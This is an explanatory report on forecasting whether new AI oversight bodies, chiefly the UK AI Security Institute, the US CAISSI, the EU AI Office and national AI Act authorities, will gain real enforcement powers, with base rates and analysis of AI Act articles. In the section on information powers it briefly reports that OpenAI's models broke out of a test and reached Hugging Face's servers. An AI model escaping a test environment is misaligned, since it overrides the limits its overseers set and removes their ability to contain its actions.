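# Forecasting whether new AI oversight bodies will gain real enforcement capacity

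## AI oversight bodies and what enforcement capacity means

An AI oversight body is a public body that tests, supervises or regulates AI companies or their products. Nearly all of these bodies are young. The United Kingdom founded its AI Security Institute in November 2023, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count ten other countries with similar organisations. The European Union has an AI Office to enforce its own AI law. Governments have created these bodies and given them mandates faster than they have provided powers, money and staff, so a body's existence is little evidence of whether it could make a large AI company act against its wishes. Few have a record long enough to show whether they could, so legislators drafting new laws and companies deciding how seriously to take existing ones have to forecast it.

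### Safety institutes and AI authorities

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests and studies advanced AI, usually by agreement with the companies that develop it and without power to compel them. An AI authority has legal power to enforce AI rules.

The UK's AI Security Institute belongs with the safety institutes. It calls itself a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on the page carrying its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Its staff examine powerful models before release and have found dozens of vulnerabilities, but companies provide the models voluntarily. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked the leading labs in September 2026 to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute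 regained access after 17 days. The government could rely only on persuasion, and the UK's AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that it had worked with the labs and with Washington to retain access.

The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order of 29 September replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". CAISSI too grew out of voluntary arrangements with companies. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News (2026), describes a tiny centre with an acting head.

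The EU AI Office, an AI authority within the European Commission, works under the AI Act. According to the Commission's overview, *AI Act*, the law bans nine practices, including social scoring, and sorts other uses by risk. National market surveillance authorities enforce much of the Act, while the AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that, under the Act's timetable, the Office could from 2 August 2026 demand documents from these providers and evaluate their models. Fines back both powers.

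A country can gain the power to enforce AI rules without its safety institute becoming the enforcer. In October 2026 the UK government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies, require tests and punish refusals. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, attacks the amendment as a power over AI companies anywhere in the world, though by Smith's own account it would reach a developer as a critical supplier, for instance to an energy company. Because the powers would go to the government, forecasts about "UK AI enforcement" and about the AI Security Institute could have different outcomes, so forecasters have to name the body they mean.

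### The four parts of enforcement capacity

Enforcement capacity is the ability to find breaches, order changes and impose penalties that hold up, and to do so repeatedly and against large companies. The last two conditions matter because many regulators can win one case, or fine a firm that cannot afford lawyers.

An oversight body's enforcement capacity has four parts. Legal power means a company breaks the law if it refuses the body's demands. Resources are the money, people and technical access the body needs to find out what a company has done. Independence is the freedom to decide a case without a minister, a president or the industry dictating the result. Willingness means the body's leaders are prepared to start a dispute with a company and see it through.

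Suppose a whistleblower reports that a lab released a model after it failed the lab's own tests for assisting cyberattacks, in a country where the law forbids this. A body with all four parts demands the test records, has its engineers repeat the tests, orders the lab to restrict the model and fines it. Without legal power, the body can only request the records, and the lab declines. If the body has legal power but only three engineers, the lab sends forty thousand pages of records and replaces the model with a newer one before the engineers finish reading them. Even if the engineers finish on time, a minister who hopes the lab will build a data centre in the region may press the head of the body not to act. Without such interference, the head may still prefer writing to the lab over taking it to court. In all four cases of failure, the model is not restricted and the lab pays no fine.

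Capacity is therefore more like the product of its parts than their sum. If a body scores 0.9 out of 1 on three parts and 0.1 on the fourth, the average is 0.7 but the product is about 0.07. These numbers are only illustrative, but it is easy to overestimate capacity in this way, because a generous budget or a severe statute attracts attention and the missing part usually does not.

Multiplying the parts is too strict in places, because a body short of engineers can use outside experts. The AI Act, for example, lets the AI Office appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. Independence is harder to score than the other parts. Critics cited in the ABC News report fear that closeness to the White House could lead officials to alter or mute CAISSI's findings in deference to the industry, while others expect the same closeness to bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. Both could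 happen. A body controlled by a president who wants to punish AI companies might even enforce hard for a while, but its capacity would depend on the president staying interested.

Safety institutes can have influence without enforcement capacity. When a lab fixes a vulnerability because British testers found it, the testers have changed the lab's conduct and made the public safer. But the lab chose to cooperate, and a third party with more leverage can quickly change that choice, as the institute's 17 days without access show.

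### Paper regulators and isomorphic mimicry

A paper regulator exists in law but lacks the staff, money, leadership or will to enforce. Outsiders can find it hard to distinguish from a working regulator because it also has a founding statute, a website, an annual report and a delegation at international meetings.

In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) offered an explanation of how organisations like this arise and last. They wanted to understand why decades of administrative reform by poor countries and their donors had produced very little ability to administer anything. One of the two causes they identified is isomorphic mimicry, in which a government copies the outward form of an institution that works elsewhere, and the form serves "to camouflage a persistent lack of function". A hoverfly has no sting, but its wasp-like stripes keep most birds away. Pritchett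 and colleagues argue that copied forms similarly allow donors and recipients to keep running reform programmes while seldom achieving reform.

Their other cause is premature load bearing, in which outsiders routinely place unrealistic expectations on a young organisation and the strain undercuts its learning, legitimacy and political support. A body can therefore fail because people asked too much of it too early, even if no one intended a façade. In May 2026, Christoph saw a roughly similar risk at the AI Office, where a proposed amending law would add supervisory duties to an office already short of resources for its existing ones.

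The theory concerns developing countries, and Britain and the EU generally have enough administrative ability, but some of it still applies. Britain helped set up several of the ten institutes that followed its own, a relationship somewhat like that between donor and recipient. But those institutes copied a testing body without powers. An institute that says openly that it tests models by agreement is not a regulator in name only, because no law requires it to regulate. The charge of mimicry starts to apply when a government presents such an institute as its way of controlling AI companies.

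Any government can copy another body's name or statute, or get a seat in an international network, within a year or so. These formal features should therefore change a forecast only a little, however many of them a new body has. A court upholding a penalty that a rich company has contested is stronger evidence of enforcement capacity, because it is very hard to fake.

### Activity, capacity and the six stages

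A body's activity is what it can be seen doing, such as issuing guidance, opening cases or publishing research, while its capacity is what it could make a company do. A body can have much of one and little of the other. According to the ABC News report in early November 2026, CAISSI was no longer publishing its research. On 24 November, however, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited public comment on a CAISSI draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability that an AI system gives its user. The centre was evidently still working, but it had no power over companies at either time. Conversely, a regulator with a fearsome reputation may do very little in a given year because it doesn't need to.

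Six stages, each with an event that an outsider can date, help to keep activity and capacity apart.

| Stage | Name | Event that marks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Founded | A law, decree or official announcement creates the body |
| 2 | Operating | A head is in post, staff are at work and the body is spending a budget |
| 3 | Powers in force | The date arrives from which companies must by law obey the body's demands |
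| 4 | First compulsory step | The body makes a demand that a company cannot lawfully ignore, such as a formal request for documents |
| 5 | First binding order or penalty | The body issues a decision that obliges a named company to change something or to pay |
| 6 | Penalties repeated and upheld | The body has penalised more than one large company, and the penalties have survived appeal |

The UK institute is at stage 2 and, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri observe, would need legislation to go further. CAISSI is also at stage 2, if an acting head is enough to qualify. The AI Act's timetable put the AI Office at stage 3 in August 2026.

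Oversight bodies do not always go through these stages in order. A statute can bring a body's powers into force on a fixed date even if the body has no staff to use them, but that body has not reached stage 3 in any useful sense. A body should count as reaching a stage only when it has passed all the earlier ones. A body that later loses its leader and half its engineers has returned to stage 1, whatever its powers.

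Real enforcement capacity begins at stage 6. At each earlier milestone, a company can still resist. It can delay its response to a document request, and it can appeal a first fine, perhaps for years, until a court annuls the fine or the body settles for less. Even if one penalty stands, the breach may have been unusually clear or the defendant unusually careless. By the time several large companies have lost, the courts have tested the body's reading of the law and the quality of its evidence, and lawyers for other companies have to take those rulings into account when advising their clients.

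With a threshold this strict, a forecast about stage 6 may take most of a decade to resolve because appeals are slow, so stages 4 and 5 have to serve as interim checks. The threshold also fits binding commitments poorly. Under the AI Act, a provider can offer commitments to deal with a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. There is no fine, and there may be nothing to appeal. Such a decision belongs at stage 5 because it obliges a named company to do something, but an office that worked entirely through commitments might control the industry well and never formally reach stage 6.

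### The trouble with counting penalties

It is hard to judge an oversight body's enforcement capacity from the number of penalties it imposes. A body may impose few because it is weak, or because companies fear it enough to obey the law. A high number may reflect strength or easy targets.

A little arithmetic makes the problem plain. The expected number of penalties in a year is

penalties = N × b × d × p

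where N is the number of companies under the rules, b the share of them that break the rules, d the share of breaches that the body detects, and p the share of detected breaches that end in a penalty. Take 100 companies and a strong regulator. Only 2 percent of the companies break the rules, the regulator detects half of the breaches, and every detected breach leads to a penalty: 100 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 1 = 1. Under a weak regulator half the companies break the rules, the regulator detects 4 percent of the breaches, and half of those cases collapse: 100 × 0.5 × 0.04 × 0.5 = 1. Each regulator can expect to report a single penalty. Ninety-eight companies obey the law in one country and fifty in the other.

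The breach rate b also depends on d and p. In the standard economic model of deterrence, a company obeys a rule when the expected penalty, d × p × F for a fine of size F, exceeds what it would gain from the breach. The maximum fine in the statute is only one of these three terms. Christoph calculates that the AI Act's ceiling of 3 percent of worldwide turnover would be more than €9 billion for a company like Alphabet, Google's parent. If the company puts its chance of ever paying a €9 billion fine at one in a hundred, the expected penalty is €90 million, and a few months' lead over a competitor could easily be worth more. Companies also consider their reputation and market access, among other things, so the model probably understates the pressure on them. But it explains why a rarely used power can lose its effect even when the maximum fine remains very large.

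The EU's enforcement of its Digital Services Act, which governs large online platforms, shows how hard it can be to judge enforcement capacity. The duties took effect in August 2023, and within months the Commission had opened proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, AliExpress, Meta and others. None of these early cases produced a fine in the first year, so a count of penalties would put the Commission's capacity at zero. Christoph argues that the platforms nonetheless adjusted their behaviour once they saw the Commission demanding information and publishing preliminary findings. That is plausible, but it is one analyst's judgement, with no measurement of the platforms' behaviour before and after. The argument supports the claim that the Commission had reached stage 4 quickly and that companies noticed.

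The most direct evidence, where it exists or can be collected, is an estimate of the breach rate that does not depend on the body's own caseload, such as one based on random inspections of companies or tests by outside researchers. If thorough checks find few breaches, a low number of penalties suggests deterrence. Without such checks, it could reflect either deterrence or weak enforcement. If journalists, whistleblowers and competitors keep uncovering violations that the regulator missed, then the probability of detection, d, is low, and a low number of penalties is a sign of weakness.

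Comparing jurisdictions can help, since a company that fears a regulator should behave differently in that regulator's territory. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of model releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK, relative to the United States. Smith attributes this to regulatory friction. But Britain's institute cannot compel anyone, so the British delays must have another cause, perhaps other laws or commercial priorities, which may also explain much of the EU figure. A late release is also a poor measure of compliance, because the company may have spent the time fixing a fault or only filling in forms.

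When an oversight body issues many penalties, the total is less informative than who was penalised and for what. Two hundred fines on small firms for late paperwork would look impressive in an annual report but leave the largest labs untouched. More useful evidence includes how many of the penalised companies were large, whether they contested the decision, how the fine compared with the profit from the breach, whether anyone collected it, and how the appeal court ruled. Companies' responses are also informative, because some are expensive. A firm that hires compliance engineers, or spends heavily on fighting an order, evidently believes that the order has force. If a firm leaves formal letters unanswered for months and suffers nothing, it has learned that the body does not enforce its demands.

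An empty enforcement record is less ambiguous for a new body than for an old one. Deterrence depends on reputation, and a new body has had little chance to earn one, so an empty record in its early years should usually count as a lack of capacity or a lack of time. The exception is a body that inherits a reputation. The European Commission had brought competition cases for years before it began enforcing the Digital Services Act, so companies had reason to take its first letter seriously.

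### Reference classes and base rates

New AI oversight bodies have so little history that a forecast has to rely on the records of other bodies. A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply a starting probability. The base rate is how often the outcome in question occurred in that set. In a hypothetical example, a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that a new AI authority will reach stage 6 within eight years, and finds that 10 of 40 older regulators with comparable powers did so in that time. The 40 regulators are the reference class, and the base rate is 25 percent. The forecaster starts there and adjusts up or down for the new authority's particular circumstances, such as a large budget or a hostile government.

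If 12 of the 40 regulators are less than eight years old and have not yet reached stage 6, they have not failed. Leaving them out gives a rate of 10 in 28, about 36 percent. Lists of regulators also tend to omit those that governments have abolished or merged. If 12 such regulators are missing from the list and none of them ever reached stage 6, including them brings the rate back down to 10 in 40, or 25 percent.

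Reasonable people will choose different reference classes. The closest match for an AI safety institute is another AI safety institute, but the British one was only three years old in November 2026, and none has existed for eight years, so the class cannot yet provide an eight-year rate. Older regulators have longer records but are less similar. Telecoms regulators had to deal with a few very large companies that knew far more than they did, and data protection authorities have faced some of the same technology companies that now build AI. Work on institution-building in general suggests that progress will be slow. Devpolicy's *Isomorphic mimicry* (2011), a blog post on an earlier paper by Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, gives as one of its main lessons that the quality of governance very rarely improves fast.

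For a body without powers, forecasters need to estimate the chance that a legislature will give it real powers and the chance that it will reach stage 6 once it has them. They can base only the second estimate on a reference class of regulators. A forecaster who puts the first chance at 30 percent and the second at 25 percent should put the overall chance of reaching stage 6 at 0.30 × 0.25, or 7.5 percent.

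## From law to working office: how often new bodies are set up late

A law that creates an oversight body, or orders a government to create one, only gets that body to stage 1. Before it can start work, someone has to choose the institution, give it legal authority, appoint a head, find the money, hire staff and write procedures. The EU AI Act is a good test of how long this takes because it gave 27 governments the same task and the same deadline, 2 August 2025, which most of them missed. By then, each government had to name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems already on sale, and at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the organisations that certify high-risk systems before sale. Each also had to pick one market surveillance authority as its single point of contact for the public, the Commission and other countries.

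### Where each step stalls

Governments stall in choosing an institution when several agencies have a claim to the work. Banks, hospitals, broadcasters and employers all use AI, and each already has a regulator. According to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025), France's decision was delayed for months, reportedly because officials could not decide how to divide the powers. In the 14 countries whose plans Pinto could examine, the number of market surveillance authorities ranged from one to 13.

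The next step is a national law. The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies in every member state directly, but a national agency usually needs a domestic law before it can use new powers against them. Luxembourg's government introduced its bill in December 2024, eight months before the deadline. The bill was still a draft on 17 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the national authorities, last updated its survey. Elections can also pause the process. Germany held an early election in 2025, and its cabinet did not adopt a bill until February 2026.

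A government can look for a head while parliament debates the bill, but it generally can't appoint one until the office legally exists. The appointment therefore tends to come too late for the new head to hire anyone before the office opens.

New bodies normally get their money through an annual budget, and one that misses a budget may wait a year for the next. A government can also give an existing regulator new duties without extra money. Irish Legal News' *No additional funding provided to bodies gaining AI regulation powers* reports that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, contacted nine public bodies that protect fundamental rights. The AI Act entitles such bodies to see documents that companies keep under the Act. Seven of the nine replied, and none of the seven had received extra funding since the government designated them, on time, in October 2024.

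Pinto notes that an authority may put off reorganising its teams and hiring specialists until the government formally designates it. Procedures come last, including a way to receive complaints, rules for setting penalties and an agreement on which authority takes which case. Denmark still had no national route for complaints on 6 August 2026, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), although Danish law had named authorities a year earlier.

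Most of these steps have to happen in order, so small risks of delay add up, and a timetable can be likely to slip even when each step looks safe on its own. If six steps each had an independent 85 percent chance of finishing on schedule, the chance that all six would do so is 0.85⁶, or about 38 percent.

The European Commission seems to have expected some member states to be late. Five weeks before the deadline, Roberto Viola, its director-general for digital policy, sent all of them a letter, *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). He reminded them to notify the Commission of their authorities and penalty rules, and to report each authority's money and staff and assess whether these were adequate. An annex listed what states should send instead if their laws would not be ready: the remaining steps, the expected date of adoption and any political events that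 might change it.

### Why the counts disagree

Pinto searched official websites, draft laws and press reports from February to July 2025. A week before the deadline, 13 states had not announced their authorities and 21 had not put an implementing bill before parliament. Four others had bills in parliament, though Romania's did not deal with the authorities. Only Denmark and Lithuania had finished the legal process. Pinto relied on public documents, often in machine translation, so the survey may have missed some decisions. Cyprus, for example, had published no bill but was among the first states to notify the Commission.

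Progress looks even slower on the Commission's own list of single points of contact. The list had seven countries in September 2025, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, and eight in March 2026, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a note for the European Parliament's research service (Marcelin, 2026). The Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page still listed eight in April, and marked three of them (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) with an asterisk because the national decision was not final.

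The Future of Life Institute found that by 17 June nine states had designated both kinds of authority. Another 12 had a pending proposal, an announcement or one authority in place, and six had designated nobody. Only five of the nine were among the eight countries on the Commission's April list, so the increase from eight to nine may not show progress. The other four, Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, had blank entries on that list. Latvia, Luxembourg and Spain were on the list but, by the Institute's count, had not designated both kinds of authority.

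"Designated" may mean that a government has announced its choice of authority, put it in a draft law, given it legal force, or notified the Commission. These steps can happen months apart and sometimes out of order. Pliauškaitė's *EU AI Act Regulatory Directory*, a tool from a professional association for privacy specialists, separates official designations from those that exist only in a draft or another formal communication. Other trackers use different criteria. Cullen International's *Only a few EU countries have designated competent authorities* looked for national AI laws in April 2026 and found them in only three of 19 countries, Denmark, Finland and Italy. That method misses Ireland, which had named its authorities through ministerial regulations.

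*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) gives one of the more generous counts, mapping 72 bodies across the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway in September 2026. About 93 percent of the 30 countries had an identifiable model of supervision. But the map includes Belgium's telecoms regulator, which in June was only the expected choice under a coalition agreement. Cabas Arráiz also found authorities in national law that did not yet appear on the Commission's sites, and attributes this to administrative delays in updating the sites.

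| Date | Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Pinto | States that had legally designated their authorities | 2 of 27 |
| September 2025 | Technology's Legal Edge | Contact points on the Commission's list | 7 of 27 |
| March 2026 | Marcelin | Contact points on the Commission's list | 8 of 27 |
| April 2026 | Cullen International | Countries with a national AI law | 3 of 19 |
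| June 2026 | Future of Life Institute | States with both kinds of authority designated | 9 of 27 |
| September 2026 | Cabas Arráiz | Countries with an identifiable model of supervision | 28 of 30 |

Legal designation is the most useful of these events for forecasting, since companies can ignore an authority that exists only in a draft. A question such as "Will Poland have an AI authority by the end of 2026?" is unusable unless it specifies which of these events counts. Poland's lower house passed a bill in June 2026 to create a new commission, so the country had announced and drafted an authority that did not yet legally exist.

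Even legal designation can be partial. B.T. reported in August 2026 that Denmark had not yet named its national supervisor, while the Future of Life Institute counts Denmark among the nine. Perhaps the 2025 Danish law did not cover the duties that had just taken effect, such as the requirement that chatbots tell users they are talking to a machine. Confirming this would require reading the law.

### Ireland, Spain and France

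Ireland gave the work to existing regulators. It named eight in March 2025 and seven more on 16 September, six weeks after the deadline. They include the central bank, the data protection and communications regulators, and the health and safety authority. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (2025) explained that each body's new functions should follow its existing remit and expertise.

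The government promised to set up an AI Office of Ireland, separate from the EU AI Office in Brussels, by 2 August 2026 to coordinate the fifteen. It published the bill on 19 June, according to the Oireachtas Library & Research Service's *Bill Digest* (2026), and the president signed it on 21 July. Ministers announced the first chief executive, Paul Byrne, on 30 July in the department's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026). The department's *Minister Burke approves appointment of members to Oifig IS na hÉireann Board* (2026) announced the board members on 5 August, three days after the office was due to open. Ireland met its target, but the office could hardly have been ready to do much, since its chief executive had been announced only three days earlier.

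The same act gave the fifteen regulators escalating sanctions, from formal notices through product bans and seizures to fines and prosecution. Most of them had therefore been named AI authorities at least ten months before they had all these powers. The new office began as a coordinator and would not investigate companies. While the bill was before parliament, TechCentral.ie pointed out that this might conflict with the AI Act, which requires the single point of contact to be a market surveillance authority. *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law*, a briefing by the law firm Matheson, reported an intention to designate the office as one, and the government said it would bring further legislation in the autumn.

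The department's *Budget 2026* (2025) gives no separate figure for the office. The department received a €25.5 million increase in its funding for running costs, to be shared between the office, tourism marketing, two enterprise agencies and several other priorities, so the office's share is at most €25.5 million and probably far lower. Some existing regulators were short of money too. *Irish privacy watchdog seeks extra funding to handle expanded role* (Kroet, 2025) reported in June 2025 that the Data Protection Commission wanted more money for its new tasks, including those under the AI Act.

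Spain took the opposite approach and built a specialised agency, the Spanish Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Agency (AESIA). It was the first country to do so, founding AESIA in 2023, before the EU had adopted the AI Act and two years ahead of the deadline. Yet in June 2026, ten months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute still classed Spain as only partly clear, because the national law was a draft and the notifying authority was a proposal.

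AESIA may still turn out stronger than its Irish counterparts, because it has no older duties that its managers could put ahead of AI, as a railway or utilities regulator easily could. But a central bank that has fined firms for decades starts as an AI authority with investigators, lawyers and a reputation, all of which AESIA has had to acquire.

France chose almost the same design as Ireland, but its plan stalled. The economy ministry published the plan, which covered 17 existing authorities, in September 2025. According to *EU AI Act Implementation*, an article on the research site AI-Regulation.com, the data protection authority would oversee 15 kinds of AI use, the consumer protection directorate 14 and the media regulator seven. The last two would share nearly all of theirs with at least one other body, so the plan needed a careful division of labour. The authorities would share technical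 experts from the cybersecurity agency and a government centre that studies digital platforms, so that each would not have to recruit its own.

The pool is a sensible response to small budgets and a shortage of specialists. But the French plan needed parliament's approval, and the government removed the clauses on AI authorities from a wider bill on EU law before submitting it. There was no new date in January 2026, and the plan was still only a proposal by June.

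The legal route explains more of the gap between Ireland and France than the design does, since both countries spread the work over existing regulators. Irish ministers could name authorities by regulation and leave the long bill for later, whereas the French plan needed a place in a crowded legislative programme. A government that gives such a bill priority can still get it through parliament without a long delay. Denmark's law took effect on the day of the deadline, Italy's two months after it and Finland's five months after it.

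### A base rate for lateness

The AI Act's record gives a starting probability for bodies that need a government to act by a fixed date. Two of 27 member states (7 percent) had legally designated their authorities on time, and nine (33 percent) had done so ten and a half months later. Pinto and the Future of Life Institute used slightly different criteria, but the broad picture is reliable enough.

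Of the 25 late states, seven had finished by mid-June 2026. If the rest kept finishing at the same rate, about 3 percent of those remaining each month, half of the 25 would still be unfinished in June 2027. That is probably too pessimistic, because 12 of the remaining 18 had at least taken a first step and several had bills close to adoption. It seems reasonable to estimate that 50 to 65 percent of all 27 states would have finished by the end of 2026. Much of the uncertainty is about how many of those bills passed in the autumn.

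The AI Act also told governments to list the bodies that protect fundamental rights by 2 November 2024. Italy had still not done so nine months later, but all 27 member states had complied by June 2026. This was easier than creating new bodies, since governments only had to identify existing ones.

The EU's Deforestation Regulation is a closer match because it required states to designate, by 30 December 2023, authorities that inspect companies and can impose penalties. In November 2026, the Commission opened cases against Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland for failing to designate these authorities or to notify it of them, according to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026). Bulgaria had covered every commodity except rubber. At most 23 of 27 states, or 85 percent, had therefore met both requirements in full almost three years after the deadline. The share could be lower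 if the Commission did not open cases against every state that fell short.

Based on these records, a government has roughly a less than 10 percent chance of designating a body on time, about a one in three chance of doing so within a year and perhaps an 80 percent chance within three years. Setting up a working office takes longer. These estimates may also be too high for entirely new agencies, because Cabas Arráiz found that two thirds of the countries spread supervision over existing sectoral regulators, which already have a head, an office and a payroll. A forecast for a new agency, such as Poland's planned commission, should therefore start lower.

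A country's poor record on one law justifies only a modest adjustment to the estimate for the next, because there are so few cases. Bulgaria and Greece, which had not completed their deforestation designations, were also among the six states with no AI authority in June 2026. Malta, though, had finished its AI designations.

The threat of legal action should change the estimate even less. The Commission warns on its website that it may open an infringement procedure against a state that fails to name its AI authorities. It first sends the state a letter, which the state has two months to answer. It may then issue a formal opinion and take the case to the EU's Court of Justice. In the deforestation cases, the Commission sent the letters nearly three years after the deadline. A minister choosing between two bills for this year's timetable has little reason to worry about a letter that may not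 arrive until after they have left office.

### What a late start predicts

Because almost every state was late, lateness is a weak predictor of which authorities will eventually be strong. Suppose that nine of the 27 national systems will one day enforce the Act well, and that both punctual states are among them. Then seven of the nine effective systems, or 78 percent, were late, as were all 18 of the others. The likelihood ratio, which is the rate of lateness among effective systems divided by the rate among the others, is 0.78. Learning that a state missed the deadline would lower its chance of success from 33 percent to 28 percent. The real drop could be smaller, since nobody yet knows whether the two punctual states, Denmark and Lithuania, will enforce the Act well.

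An authority that gains its legal basis 18 months late cannot issue its first fine on the original timetable, and it still has to hire people. Such a delay should therefore lower the probability of reaching a milestone by a fixed date more than the probability that the body will ever be effective. If a regulator typically needs five years from designation to its first penalties upheld on appeal, an 18-month delay pushes that milestone past a six-year horizon without making the regulator any weaker.

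The delay may do little harm where high-risk systems are concerned, because the EU has postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028, which gives late governments time to prepare. According to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*, other rules were already enforceable in August 2026, including the bans on certain practices and most transparency duties. A company breaking those rules in a country without a designated authority faced little risk of enforcement by that country. The largest developers gain less from national delays, because the EU AI Office supervises their general-purpose models.

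The reason for a delay is more informative than its length. If an election delays a bill, the new government can take it up again with only time lost. A dispute between agencies is more worrying, because they may carry it into their casework and leave companies unsure which agency they answer to. The worst sign is a government that avoids spending money, because the new authority is likely to remain weak even after the law passes. Ireland designated its fundamental-rights bodies by the deadline, but the Law Society of Ireland's *More resources needed for AI regulators* quotes Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who understood that only one of them had the necessary AI expertise. Shrishak was campaigning for more funding, but the bodies' own replies about money support the concern.

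## Legal powers, and bodies that wait for them

An authority with a head and an office can still do only what the law allows. To make a company change a dangerous product, a regulator generally needs five powers: to demand information, to test or inspect, to order changes, to stop a product and to impose fines. Several AI oversight bodies have none of these and are waiting for a legislature to grant them. The EU AI Office has all five, so its rules are a useful example of how the powers fit together.

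The European Commission publishes the current text of the AI Act online. Four articles contain the powers over general-purpose AI models: *Article 91* on information, *Article 92* on evaluations, *Article 93* on corrective measures and *Article 101* on fines. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, but not every model has to comply yet. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, providers generally have until August 2027 to bring models they put on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

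### What each power is for

A regulator that cannot demand information has to rely on what companies choose to publish. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and got into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident "from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand the technical documents that providers must keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline.

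Documents are limited as evidence because a company writes them. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that a model's safety also depends on judgements, such as which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. Providers do not have to disclose these as decisions, so an official could read a complete file and still miss the most important one.

The power to test lets a regulator check the company's claims against the model itself. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to assess compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, meaning one serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It must first consult a board of member states' representatives. The Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let the Commission ask for as much access as the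 company's own employees have. That can include the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators did, which is sensible because a company that knew the test questions could train its next model to pass them.

A regulator that finds a fault but cannot order a repair has to choose between a critical report and a punishment. Article 93 gives the Commission another option, which is to "request" changes. These requests work as orders because a provider that ignores one risks a fine. The Commission can request compliance with the duties that apply to all providers, but this part of Article 93 does not cover the extra duties for models with systemic risk, which are in a different article. To request measures against a systemic risk, the Commission needs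 an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern". An office that struggles to carry out evaluations would therefore also struggle to order changes to the most dangerous models.

The power to stop a product matters because investigations and appeals take years, and people keep using the product in the meantime. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, the procedural rules let it keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage. These powers work best when the model runs on the company's own servers. If the company has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies that other people have downloaded. A provider can also tell the regulator that it has shut down the offending model and now uses a different one, as Harshvardhan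 Pandit of Trinity College Dublin points out in Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

Fines give companies a reason to comply when an oversight body uses its other four powers. Without fines, a lab that refuses to hand over its test results loses only goodwill.

### Commitments instead of orders

The AI Office can also settle a case by accepting binding commitments from a provider. The provider can offer them during what the Act calls a structured dialogue, before the Commission requests any measures. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where a company can end an investigation by promising to change its conduct, without a formal finding that it broke the law.

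A settlement saves a small office years of litigation, but the office may accept vague commitments to close the file. The procedural rules let the Commission reopen a case if the company breaks its commitments or supplied misleading information. However, Article 101 does not list a broken commitment as grounds for a fine, so the Commission might have to reopen the case and prove some other breach first. Anyone assessing a future settlement should therefore check whether it contains measurable promises, such as a named test that the model has to pass by a certain date.

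### How large the fines can be

Article 101 caps fines at 3 percent of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same cap applies whether a provider breaks its main duties, ignores a requested measure, withholds information or refuses access to a model. A provider can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently.

Christoph gives a lower maximum fine, 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million, for failures over information and access, but Article 101 contains no such provision. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's guide, places those figures in Article 99(5), which punishes companies for giving misleading information to national authorities and certification bodies. A lower maximum would encourage companies to hide evidence. A company with a turnover of €50 billion would risk at most €500 million for withholding documents that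 might expose it to a fine of €1.5 billion. Because Article 101 sets the same maximum for both offences, the company gains much less by withholding them.

The Commission has to send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, which can run to 50 pages plus annexes. If the Commission imposes a fine, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission normally has five years from the breach to impose a fine, but that period starts again whenever it requests information, asks for access, invites the company to a structured dialogue or opens proceedings. The outer limit is ten years, not counting time in court. A lawful and fairly active investigation could therefore finish too late for a forecasting question that closes in 2031.

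### New powers over AI products

In July 2026, the amending law that Christoph had expected came into force. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, typically a chatbot from the company that trained the model. The Office also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for some sensitive areas, including systems that police forces, border agencies and banks provide.

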